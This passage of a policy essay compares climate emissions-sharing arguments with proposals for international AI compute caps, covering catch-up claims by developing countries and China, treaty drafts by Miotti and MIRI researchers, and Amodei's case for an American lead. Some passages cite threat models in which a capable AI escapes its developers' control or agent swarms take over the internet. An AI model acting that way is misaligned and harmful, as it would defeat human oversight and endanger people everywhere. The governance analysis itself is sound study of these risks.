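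Still, the lack of an owner doesn't imply equal division. Travellers who find a well in the desert might reasonably give more water to whoever is closest to dying of thirst. In "Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions" (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue similarly argued that it is unfair to ask some people to give up necessities, such as a methane-emitting rice field that feeds a poor family, so that others can keep luxuries, such as expensive cars that emit exhaust.

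His distinction supports a guaranteed minimum, which may be more or less than an equal share. During a slow convergence, poor people could fall short of the minimum while rich countries still had entitlements to use for luxuries. Equal shares might not protect poor people afterwards either, because under the budget that Höhne and Moltmann used, everyone's share in 2050 would be only about 0.6 to 0.7 tonnes. Whether a person could live decently on that would depend mostly on the price of clean energy. The Greenhouse Development Rights framework is designed to protect the minimum directly, though it relies on the rough assumption that emissions rise in proportion to income.

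Simon Caney, another philosopher, objected in "Just Emissions" (2012) to dividing emissions in isolation from other goods. People want heat, food and transport, and emissions are only one means of getting them. A household with cheap hydropower can live well on a small allowance, but one that depends on coal in a cold region cannot. It seems arbitrary to equalise emissions while leaving income, land and other natural resources unequal.

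One reply is that climate negotiators cannot redistribute land or wealth but must divide an emissions budget. That makes equal shares a workable rule, though Meyer claimed more for them than that. Caney's objection also does little to help rich countries, because if fairness depends on everything people have, the poor would seem to be owed more than an equal share of emissions, or help of equivalent value.

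The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein raised more practical objections in "Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?" (2009). Tradable permits are worth money, so equal shares would move a great deal of wealth from countries such as the United States to populous countries with low emissions. Posner and Sunstein thought this a crude way to help the poor, because population is an unreliable measure of poverty and the governments that received the permits might not pass on the benefit. They thought direct aid could be better targeted. Shares based on population might also reward population growth, and the United States was unlikely to agree to them.

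To address the population problem, the Global Commons Institute proposed not counting new people after an agreed year. *Convergence formula* points out that a country that keeps growing would then have to spread a fixed share over more people, so entitlements per person would diverge again. On the worry that governments might misuse their permits, the institute had written in 1996 that contraction and convergence applies within countries as well as between them, but it left the means for later study. A corrupt government could misuse its permits just as easily under grandfathering.

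The comparison with aid is weaker than it looks, because rich countries have not offered aid on that scale in exchange for the permits. A poor country in the negotiations would be choosing between a larger and a smaller allocation. The doubt about whether the United States would consent is harder to answer. Contraction and convergence deals with it by letting high emitters give up their advantage slowly, at the expense of everyone else. In the two-country example, the richer country gets between 460 and 830 million tonnes more than its equal share over 40 years, depending on the convergence date, and all of it comes from the poorer country's equal share.

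## The case for letting countries that are behind catch up

Countries that are behind in AI could make three arguments for being allowed to keep advancing while the leaders pause. The first is that the leaders created most of the risk and gained most from it. The second is that a freeze would make an accidental ranking permanent. The third is that countries that gain nothing from an agreement have little reason to join it or comply with it. Developing countries used similar arguments in the climate talks, where they won an exemption from numerical emissions limits in the Kyoto Protocol and less demanding wording in the Paris Agreement.

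### Duties graded by capacity

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contains a detailed proposal for unequal AI duties. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the study. Its contributors included staff of Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese state institutes, so a Chinese delegation might well use its arguments, although the study doesn't bind the Chinese government.

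According to the study, developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens under rules they had little part in writing. The study cites a UN count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly developing countries, took part in none.

As a remedy, the contributors propose to "assign obligations based on development levels, technological capacity, and governance foundation". The leading developers would assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them. The study cites as precedents the climate convention's common but differentiated responsibilities and the World Trade Organization's "special and differential treatment", which gives developing countries concessions such as extra time to apply trade rules.

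The contributors also want to help poorer countries catch up. By their figures, Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and AI processors there cost 10 to 30 times as much, relative to income, as in developed countries. They propose controlled sharing of algorithms, data and computing power, special development funds, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets.

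The World Internet Conference study calls for international rules on critical resources such as computing power, but it contains no chip quotas, no cap on compute and no date by which countries should become equal. It also says that states facing a catastrophic risk should be able to act together to suspend hazardous research and halt dangerous deployments. This would be an emergency measure rather than a standing limit, and the study does not discuss whether countries that are behind would have to stop at the same point as the leaders.

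Any grading by development level would have to cope with large differences among developing countries. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort these countries into four types by what they can do and what they want from AI governance:

- Most members of the African Union put development first.
- The Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN try to balance outside rules against their own needs.
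- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia seek control over their own technology and regulation.
- Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly work within frameworks that others have built.

Cai and Guan trace the differences to unequal access to infrastructure, the concentration of capital and models in a few countries, pressure to adapt to foreign regulation, and unequal influence in international bodies. They count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. They think loose cooperation among developing countries on particular problems, such as affordable computing power, is plausible, but they do not expect these countries to form a united bloc.

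In their view, inclusion depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision". A country should be able to evaluate models, regulate what its government buys, build datasets and get access to computing power. They recommend a multilateral fund, contracts that don't lock a country into one supplier, and phased pathways for countries with little capacity. The phasing resembles a Montreal grace period, but it applies to governance and would not give any country a growing allowance of chips.

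Their typology shows a weakness in a general catch-up allowance. Permission alone would do the least for the countries with the strongest claim to help. India or the Emirates might use it to build more capable systems, but Fiji has almost nothing to build them with.

### Who is responsible for the risk

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, by Epoch AI's count. Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures that Cai and Guan quote. If AI has become dangerous enough to need a freeze, these companies did the most to make it dangerous, and their investors and customers have had most of the benefit. A freeze would require everyone else to give up opportunities because of a danger they did little to create.

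India made this kind of argument about the climate at the 2015 Paris conference, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that developing countries needed room to grow within the remaining "carbon space". He wanted advanced countries to make ambitious cuts because of their historical responsibility and because they had the most room to cut (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*).

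The climate argument depends on two physical facts. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a tonne emitted in 1900 is still contributing to warming. The safe total is also limited, so that tonne leaves less room for everyone else. AI training has no obvious equivalent of either. A finished training run leaves nothing behind that automatically makes the next one more dangerous, and a model that its developer has deleted can't harm anyone. One run also doesn't reduce the room left for others under a ceiling, because the ceiling applies to each run separately.

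Some effects of past training do last. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. But China shares responsibility for these effects. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and had overtaken American ones.

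The knowledge that leaders produce also lasts. It makes dangerous systems cheaper to build everywhere, but it has also helped followers, who can trail by only months as a result. Hale and colleagues discounted old carbon emissions partly because latecomers inherit better technology. The same reasoning would justify a much steeper discount in AI, where methods spread within months.

In AI, the closest equivalent to past emissions may be lost time. By racing, the leading companies pushed their rivals to hurry and left less time to make AI safe before it became powerful. This harms other countries, but it would be very hard to work out how much each country owes for it, because close followers add to the pressure too.

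Responsibility for a danger is also a poor reason to let others reproduce it. A company that has stored explosives in the middle of a town owes its neighbours protection and perhaps compensation, but it would be odd to compensate them with explosives. Applied to AI, the argument from responsibility supports making the leaders pay for inspections, safety research and help to countries that forgo development. The argument from gains supports the same payments and is easier to apply, because profits are easier to measure than contributions to a risk. The World Internet Conference study relies on neither argument and would give the leaders heavier duties because they are more able to carry them.

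### Fixing the ranking on one date

Chinese commentators made the second argument within days of the September slowdown calls. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leaders wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University added that established companies could afford stricter tests and audits, while newer and smaller ones would struggle. In another Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who said that "you want everyone else to slow down" when staying ahead gets harder.

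People outside China are suspicious too. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was seeking rules to protect itself. Amodei's plan to preserve the American lead also gave critics good reason for suspicion.

Ma went further and predicted that no company would actually slow down, which now looks too cynical. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, about a fifth of the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work, "at a real competitive cost". In any case, the motives matter less than the effects, because a selfish company can be right about a danger and a well-intentioned agreement can still lock in a lead.

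The ranking also partly reflects American policy. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that officials from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu gave their country only a slim chance of catching up and cited American controls on chip exports as a constraint. They may have been exaggerating, since one analyst suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy more foreign chips. But if the controls explain much of the gap, China's complaint is stronger, because the United States would have held a competitor back and then asked it to agree to stay behind.

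The argument for letting countries catch up is strong against a freeze on chip totals but much weaker against a common ceiling on capability. If the parties later lifted the ceiling, though, the earlier ranking of countries could return, because the country with the most chips could advance fastest.

The argument also has a legal version. In 1986 the UN General Assembly declared a right to development, under which all peoples may take part in and benefit from economic, social, cultural and political progress. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contains a similar right. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) argues that trade restrictions, laws or other barriers that exclude countries from AI can obstruct human rights. It cites the Kyoto Protocol as a precedent for international rules that take account of countries'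 different starting positions.

They also ask whether some AI models will become so essential that excluding people from them would violate human rights, and compare this to proposed rights to electricity and internet access. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights already includes a right to share in scientific advancement.

Kriebitz and colleagues acknowledge that the right to development is conditional and legally contested, and that some Western states are reluctant to treat it as binding. Even if every state accepted it, it would support access to AI more clearly than permission to build frontier systems, just as a right to electricity need not include a right to build a power station. It would be a stronger argument against a cap that left poor countries without enough computing power to run ordinary AI services.

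### What slow catch-up could cost

In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali. Today the ratio is about 25, because the gains from industrialisation reached Mali slowly. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how much welfare would be lost to a similar delay if AI greatly accelerated growth. Its author makes grants to speed up growth in developing countries.

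The model treats an economy as a collection of tasks, each done by people or machines. As AI improves, machines take over a growing share of the tasks and economic growth speeds up. In the central scenario, the leading economies automate every task within 15 years, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. They end up growing by 18 percent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

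The lag arises because automation is less profitable where wages are low and where machines, loans and electricity are expensive. In the model, the lag equals the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the number of halvings needed to offset the country's disadvantage. If machines are ten times less cost-effective relative to workers than in a leading economy, and their cost halves every three years, the country needs about 3.3 halvings, or ten years. Historical evidence for this figure is mixed. The internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

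The estimate covers 25 years and the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is now $4,200. By the end, their incomes would be about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag. Discounted at 4 percent a year, the lost income is worth $1.2 quadrillion today, roughly eleven times the world's annual output. Shortening the lag by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion. Each further year removed would be worth more than the one before, so ten times that sum is only about a third of the total loss.

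These numbers depend heavily on the growth rate. By a rough calculation, a country that grows by 18 percent a year for ten years ends up more than four times as rich as it would at 2 percent, which accounts for most of the fivefold gap. At 5 percent, it ends up only about a third richer. In a survey that Coefficient Giving cites, AI experts forecast growth of about 5 percent in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. The post defends 18 percent as the result of full automation, but acknowledges that its conclusion would matter much less if robots could not take over most physical work.

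The estimate is also about using AI in production and has little bearing on who trains the most capable models. China is among its leading economies, so it offers no support for Chinese catch-up at the frontier. A freeze could even narrow the gap it describes, because the gap opens when the leaders' growth accelerates. Poorer countries would still lose whatever benefits better AI would eventually have brought them. Under a cap, they could gain most by adopting the permitted systems sooner, which would require finance, electricity and machinery, and perhaps some form of benefit sharing. In the post, faster catch-up ranks second in importance, after preventing AI-caused catastrophes.

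### Why excluded countries might not comply

The third argument appeals to the leading countries' own interests. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the best reason to involve more states in AI governance may be that the rules need to be global to work, as they do for climate change and pandemics. If a country stays outside a cap, developers can move there.

Abungu and colleagues think that countries that have to fight for a voice will become deeply suspicious, and that support for any agreement will be weak. They also reject the assumption that these countries will never matter to frontier AI. India, for example, had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by 2023, four of them among the world's 500 fastest. Exclusion could also be unpopular in rich countries, many of which have large communities with family ties to the countries left out.

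One of their examples shows how developing countries can reopen rules that serve them badly. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property required every member to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. As HIV spread, South Africa and other developing countries insisted that public health came before patents. In 2001 the members confirmed that governments could license the manufacture of cheaper copies without the patent owner's consent. Two years later they let countries without suitable factories import such copies.

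The patent system survived these exceptions, and they made medicines cheaper. An exception to an AI ceiling could be more dangerous, since even a single system above the limit might cause a catastrophe. Negotiators would therefore do better to settle the terms at the start than to rely on amending them later.

Inclusion also carries a risk. If governments come to see highly capable AI as essential to development, they may push for weaker international rules or attract developers with lax local ones. Abungu and colleagues, who describe this risk, suggest including these governments early and making sure they understand the dangers as well as the benefits.

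An agreement to cap AI could offer countries that are behind reasons to join other than permission to build at the frontier. The Montreal Protocol attracted developing countries with money as well as extra time. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, call for a redistribution of resources and meaningful participation in decisions, and a cap agreement could provide both. China might want more than that, as might any other country that believed it could reach the frontier. These countries would also have the most bargaining power, because the agreement could fail if they refused to join.

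### Room under a cap, or no cap

A country that asks for time to catch up still accepts that everyone will eventually stop. That is different from refusing to stop at all, though a government might call a slowdown unfair in either case. So far, the Chinese replies have been closer to a refusal.

The Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei on 14 September by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Guo called for open and inclusive development but didn't ask for an allowance. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, "Development is paramount." According to Faisal, he also opposed restrictions that "hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another".

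But Gao would still restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). Another speaker, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation. He also called for mandatory incident reporting. Experts quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) accepted that the risks are shared and urged the major powers to cooperate.

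These positions leave open whether China would accept a ceiling at the level of the best American system if it had time to reach it. An explicit offer would test this better than a general call to slow down. Accepting would mean that Beijing had objected to a permanent American lead, while refusing even though American developers had to stop first would mean that it objected to the cap itself.

Gao's alternative has a practical problem. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits set for it. A rule aimed only at models that exceed those limits might therefore take effect after a developer had built one.

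## The case for one ceiling for all, and the case for keeping a lead

Some opponents of catch-up think nobody should build more capable AI for now. Others think the United States and its allies should stay ahead. Both groups might refuse a Chinese request for time to match the best American system. If an American company asked to build a more capable one, the first group would refuse again, while the second would probably agree under certain conditions.

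### A treaty with one threshold

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Each member would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the ceiling, for both civilian and military purposes. Anyone building or using a system above a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as outside audits. Members would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the compute used. They would review the thresholds at least once a year and expect to lower them as training methods improved.

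The draft gives no country a higher limit or extra time. It would enter into force after any two countries ratified it, so it could begin without the United States or China.

Miotti's draft has a single sentence on distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. Members would cooperate in good faith on "effective measures" to do this, but the draft sets no sums or deadlines, much like the original Montreal Protocol's promise of aid.

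A month before the treaty, Miotti's *Taking control* (2023) had paired the compute cap with a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, only this consortium would be allowed to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. The review describes a similar plan by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, in which a joint laboratory would build systems above a "tolerable" level of risk. Above a second, higher level, nobody could build systems until adequate controls existed.

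The draft treaty doesn't mention the consortium, but it doesn't rule one out. The ban binds states, and the members would negotiate to create an international agency to research "highly powerful" AI. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Miotti doesn't say whether the agency could train systems above the threshold to get that evidence.

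Exempting an international laboratory is hard to reconcile with the reason for the ban. If nobody knows how to control a system above the limit, the laboratory doesn't either. But if crossing the limit is safe enough for the laboratory, governments will want to cross it for their own projects. Asking countries to give something up is also easier when everyone else gives it up than when a laboratory they don't control is allowed to build it.

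Supporters could reply that a single laboratory has no rival to race against, so it can stop when a test goes badly, and that somebody must study strong systems if the ban is ever to end. This answers the worry about haste well, but it doesn't explain how the laboratory would control a system that nobody yet understands.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of highly capable AI, proposed a much more detailed ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. They also reject an exempt laboratory for now because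 they think nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to give advanced AI human values.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve each run in writing, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

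These limits are low. The earlier example, a training run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be 350 times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times the permitted compute, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. The researchers chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

They also expected training methods to improve. The compute needed to reach a given capability level has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in just over two years a developer could achieve with 10^23 FLOP what takes 10^24 today. The draft therefore also restricts the design of better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical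 diagnosis, could continue, and the agreement's technical body could approve larger training runs for uses it considered safe.

Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Members would have 120 days to find and move these chips, though the owners could keep them and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored owner could not practically reach the ceiling. Factories could keep making AI chips under inspection, but the governing council could limit annual world production.

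That council would initially consist of the United States and China. Both would have to consent to every decision, either could veto the technical body, and together they could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. They would also receive all the information that inspectors collected. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement could work without these two countries and that a small council could respond quickly. They leave open adding others.

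Other members could keep using existing AI models and specialised AI, keep their chips in monitored facilities, and do small training runs. They could also buy AI chips from one another, normally with approval. They would give up large training runs and restricted research, and could buy or sell chipmaking equipment only if both the United States and China agreed. A country that hoped to build its own chip industry might find the equipment condition the hardest to accept. It could propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt its proposals.

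Staying out would be worse, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the facilities of any state that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Kyoto attracted developing countries by asking little of them, whereas this agreement would rely on access to chips and the threat of force.

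### Dangerous whoever builds it

The argument for one ceiling starts from the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI system could pursue goals its developers never intended and escape their control. The harm would cross borders, and developers need more than good intentions to control such a system. Each additional country at the frontier is therefore another place where a catastrophe could start, however fair its claim to be there.

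For the same reason, it isn't enough for only the most careful countries to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They argue that a halt would be justified even if the chance of human extinction were only 10 percent.

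The main objection is that honest governments would obey the ceiling while a dishonest one built powerful AI in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that the agreement would rely on inspection instead of trust. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000.

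That uncertainty matters because, on their assumptions, 1,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Still, they set the ceiling below the level at which they expect AI to become dangerous, so one secret run just above it should not cause a catastrophe. To cause one, a cheat would need a much larger project or much better methods. The draft adds sales records, interviews with researchers and asylum for whistleblowers to catch such projects. These protections would weaken if methods kept improving despite the research ban.

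Amodei's November essay rejected a pause, but *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. He still opposes a delay by the United States alone, and campaigners for a pause mostly do too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the activist group Pause AI as asking primarily for an international treaty, which China would also have to sign.

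### What the leaders would keep

Even if every country obeyed the same ceiling, the leaders would start with better models, more experienced staff and far more chips. The two drafts would remove different parts of this advantage.

| Advantage | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Bans possession and use above 10^24 FLOP | Lets owners keep using them, but bans large-scale further training |
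| Staff | Leaves them free to do research | Bars them from prohibited research and monitors their employment |
| Chips | Leaves them in place, but requires countries to report large concentrations | Leaves ownership unchanged, but monitors and restricts use |

Countries would still have the means to rebuild the models that Miotti's treaty would take away. A member could withdraw with six months' notice, and the countries with the most chips and experienced staff could then be the first to build frontier models again.

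While the treaty lasted, the difference in chips would matter much less for training. If the United States could link all its chips in the October 2025 count, it could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes, while the other G7 members together would need about nine hours. At a ceiling this low, many countries could train the largest permitted model, though the leaders could still run far more copies of it.

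Under the institute's agreement, the leaders could keep using models that no newcomer would be allowed to match by training its own. This is a form of grandfathering for finished models. Countries without such models could use those whose weights are already public, but they would depend on foreign companies for the best closed models. A country a few months behind would also have no time to catch up, because the ceiling would be below models that both the United States and China have already trained.

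Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to stay in use because, in August 2025, it was not clear that these models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would have to control its use as well as its training. Models may now have reached that point, given the recursive self-improvement that Amodei described in September. If so, an agreement signed today would have to restrict the leaders more than the 2025 draft does, by limiting how they use the models they already have.

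Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes" the American lead in AI. American companies would lose the chance to extend that lead, so Washington could object. Countries that are behind could also object, because American companies could keep much of their existing advantage.

### A lead as a supply of time

Supporters of a protected lead think it matters greatly who builds the most capable AI. In November, Amodei wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", including how carefully they train and test a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, an ally with strict safeguards poses less danger than a hostile government without them, and one ceiling for both makes less sense. Scher and colleagues would answer that care is not enough when nobody has a reliable method of control.

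A lead gives a country time to work on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, before his 2026 essays, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that on safety and still be 18 months ahead. If the United States and China were level, each would fear that a delay would let the other win, so neither could risk one.

In September, Amodei explained why he thought gaining time had become worthwhile. In 2023, he wrote, models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their dangers, but researchers can learn a lot from current ones. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thought this was urgent, because within six to twelve months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

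The current lead doesn't provide that much time. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so the United States would fall behind if it slowed down by even a year, unless China slowed down too or the lead grew. Amodei wants both, so he combines talks with China with continued export controls. Anthropic has argued that action against chip smuggling and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", though the low end of that range would allow only a one-year delay for safety work if China didn't slow down.

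The other benefit of a lead is protection against hostile use. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worried that an autocratic government could use AI to strengthen its control over people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that China has an autocratic government, "operates a high-tech surveillance state", and is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. According to Semafor, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. A large lead would make it easier to do both.

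### Johnson and Bessent on slowing down

Leading Republicans shared Amodei's wish to stay ahead of China, but not his plan for using the lead. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump rejected calls to slow down and wanted minimal regulation to preserve American dominance. House Speaker Mike Johnson had taken a similar view in March, telling a technology forum, "We have to move at the speed that victory demands" (Office of Speaker Johnson, 2026).

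On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Johnson said that the United States could not adopt a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. He added that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited by Qi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but it was important to stay ahead of China. In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

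Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, so Johnson's remark about one does not quite address his position. They disagree instead about whether to give up any of the lead and who should check the companies. Amodei would accept slower progress and outside checks, while Johnson would leave the checking to the companies. Bessent's remarks are closer to Amodei's on accountability, but it is unclear from them whether he would accept slower progress.

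Ordinary safety rules may reduce the American lead less than Johnson fears. The blog Astral Codex Ten put the American advantage in compute at about ten to one and estimated that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. This is a good argument against assuming that every rule gives China a significant advantage, but it does not cover a deliberate slowdown, which would shorten the lead by months.

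### Whether the leader would use the time

The main objection to protecting a lead is that the leader may never use it to pause. A company that is ahead has customers to win and investors to satisfy, and can always point to a rival close behind. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei shares some of this worry, since his January essay named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

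He replies that the embedded evaluators he has proposed could report a company that broke its safety commitments. This answers much of Karpf's objection if the evaluators are independent and a government acts on what they find. The self-regulation Johnson proposes does not answer it, because a company could use its whole lead to get further ahead.

A protected lead could also make the race worse. If China believes the United States wants a permanent advantage, it has more reason to hurry and hide what it is doing. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that such an aggressively adversarial framing will lead to good outcomes.

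Amodei replied in the ChinaTalk interview that there would be a race anyway if the United States were not ahead. Anthropic adds that a larger lead would strengthen its efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. There is some evidence that rivals can cooperate. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline requires neither country to give up its ambitions, and China would have much more to lose from an agreement designed to keep it a year or two behind.

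## What would be divided among countries, and by what rule

A government that demanded equal treatment under an AI cap might want the same limit on training runs as the leading countries, the same number of chips, the same compute for running approved models, or the same benefits from AI that others build. The leading countries would give up far less by granting some of these demands than by granting others.

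### Four things a cap could make equal

An equal ceiling requires no division. The essay Keep the Future Human gives the example of two limits, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running AI. The second is about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. A country behind the frontier could train models up to the first limit whenever it had the hardware. With 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, that would take about 290 days. Countries with few chips would be equally free to go up to the limits but would lack the hardware to do so. The essay proposes that the United States stop first, urge others to follow, and warn them that it might resume if they refused.

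An equal stock of chips would be worth much more. A country could use its chips to train models, run them, or do experiments, or it could rent the chips out. But a budget for all AI chips would affect many businesses besides frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of them.

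A right to own chips doesn't guarantee a working data centre, either. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centres in different countries and finds that the time it takes to get power matters most, ahead of energy costs and tax incentives. A country with a slow, overloaded grid could hold a large entitlement for years and use little of it.

A narrower allowance would cover only compute for running approved models. A country could use it to serve its hospitals, schools and companies, but not to train a rival to the best American system. Equal shares per person make the most sense here, because twice as many patients need roughly twice as many answers from a medical model, whereas the compute needed to train that model doesn't depend on how many people use it. But the country would still need someone else's models, and inspectors would have to check that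 nobody was using the chips for training.

Dividing the benefits of AI equally would not require every country to own chips, because a country could receive AI services or a share of the profits while others owned the hardware and the models.

### The national caps in Plan A

The most detailed scheme of national caps is in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project. The scenario is a recommendation, called Plan A, rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

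The participating countries confine AI-run industry to closely monitored economic zones. They also cap the production of robots and compute, which may grow no more than fourfold a year. Companies bid for permits to build either and can trade the permits freely. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The government pays the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

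This limits how fast compute can grow, and the limit is generous. The American cap for 2032 is about 300 times the number of H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

Accounts of the growth rate differ. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with one of the scenario's authors, give a cap of one doubling a year, whereas fourfold growth would be two doublings. The figures may refer to different periods. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought's critique of the plan, quotes a supplement in which the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040.

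Forethought also reports that, under the plan, the United States' share of compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and the rest of the world's from 12 to 45 percent. That is a large move towards equality, but no setting of the convergence formula produces it, because the shares move different fractions of the way to equality per person. On today's populations, the American share would have moved about 59 percent of the way and the rest of the world's only halfway, while China's would have passed its equal-per-person level of about 17 percent.

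Plan A also divides a reserve of compute. The United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's data centres if they caught the other cheating, but each country would keep some compute in "cold storage", out of reach of such an attack. The shares of this reserve would stay at 80, 8 and 12 percent, so after mutual destruction the United States would again have ten times as much compute as China. The plan therefore moves towards equality in the compute countries use and applies grandfathering to the compute they would have left if the deal collapsed.

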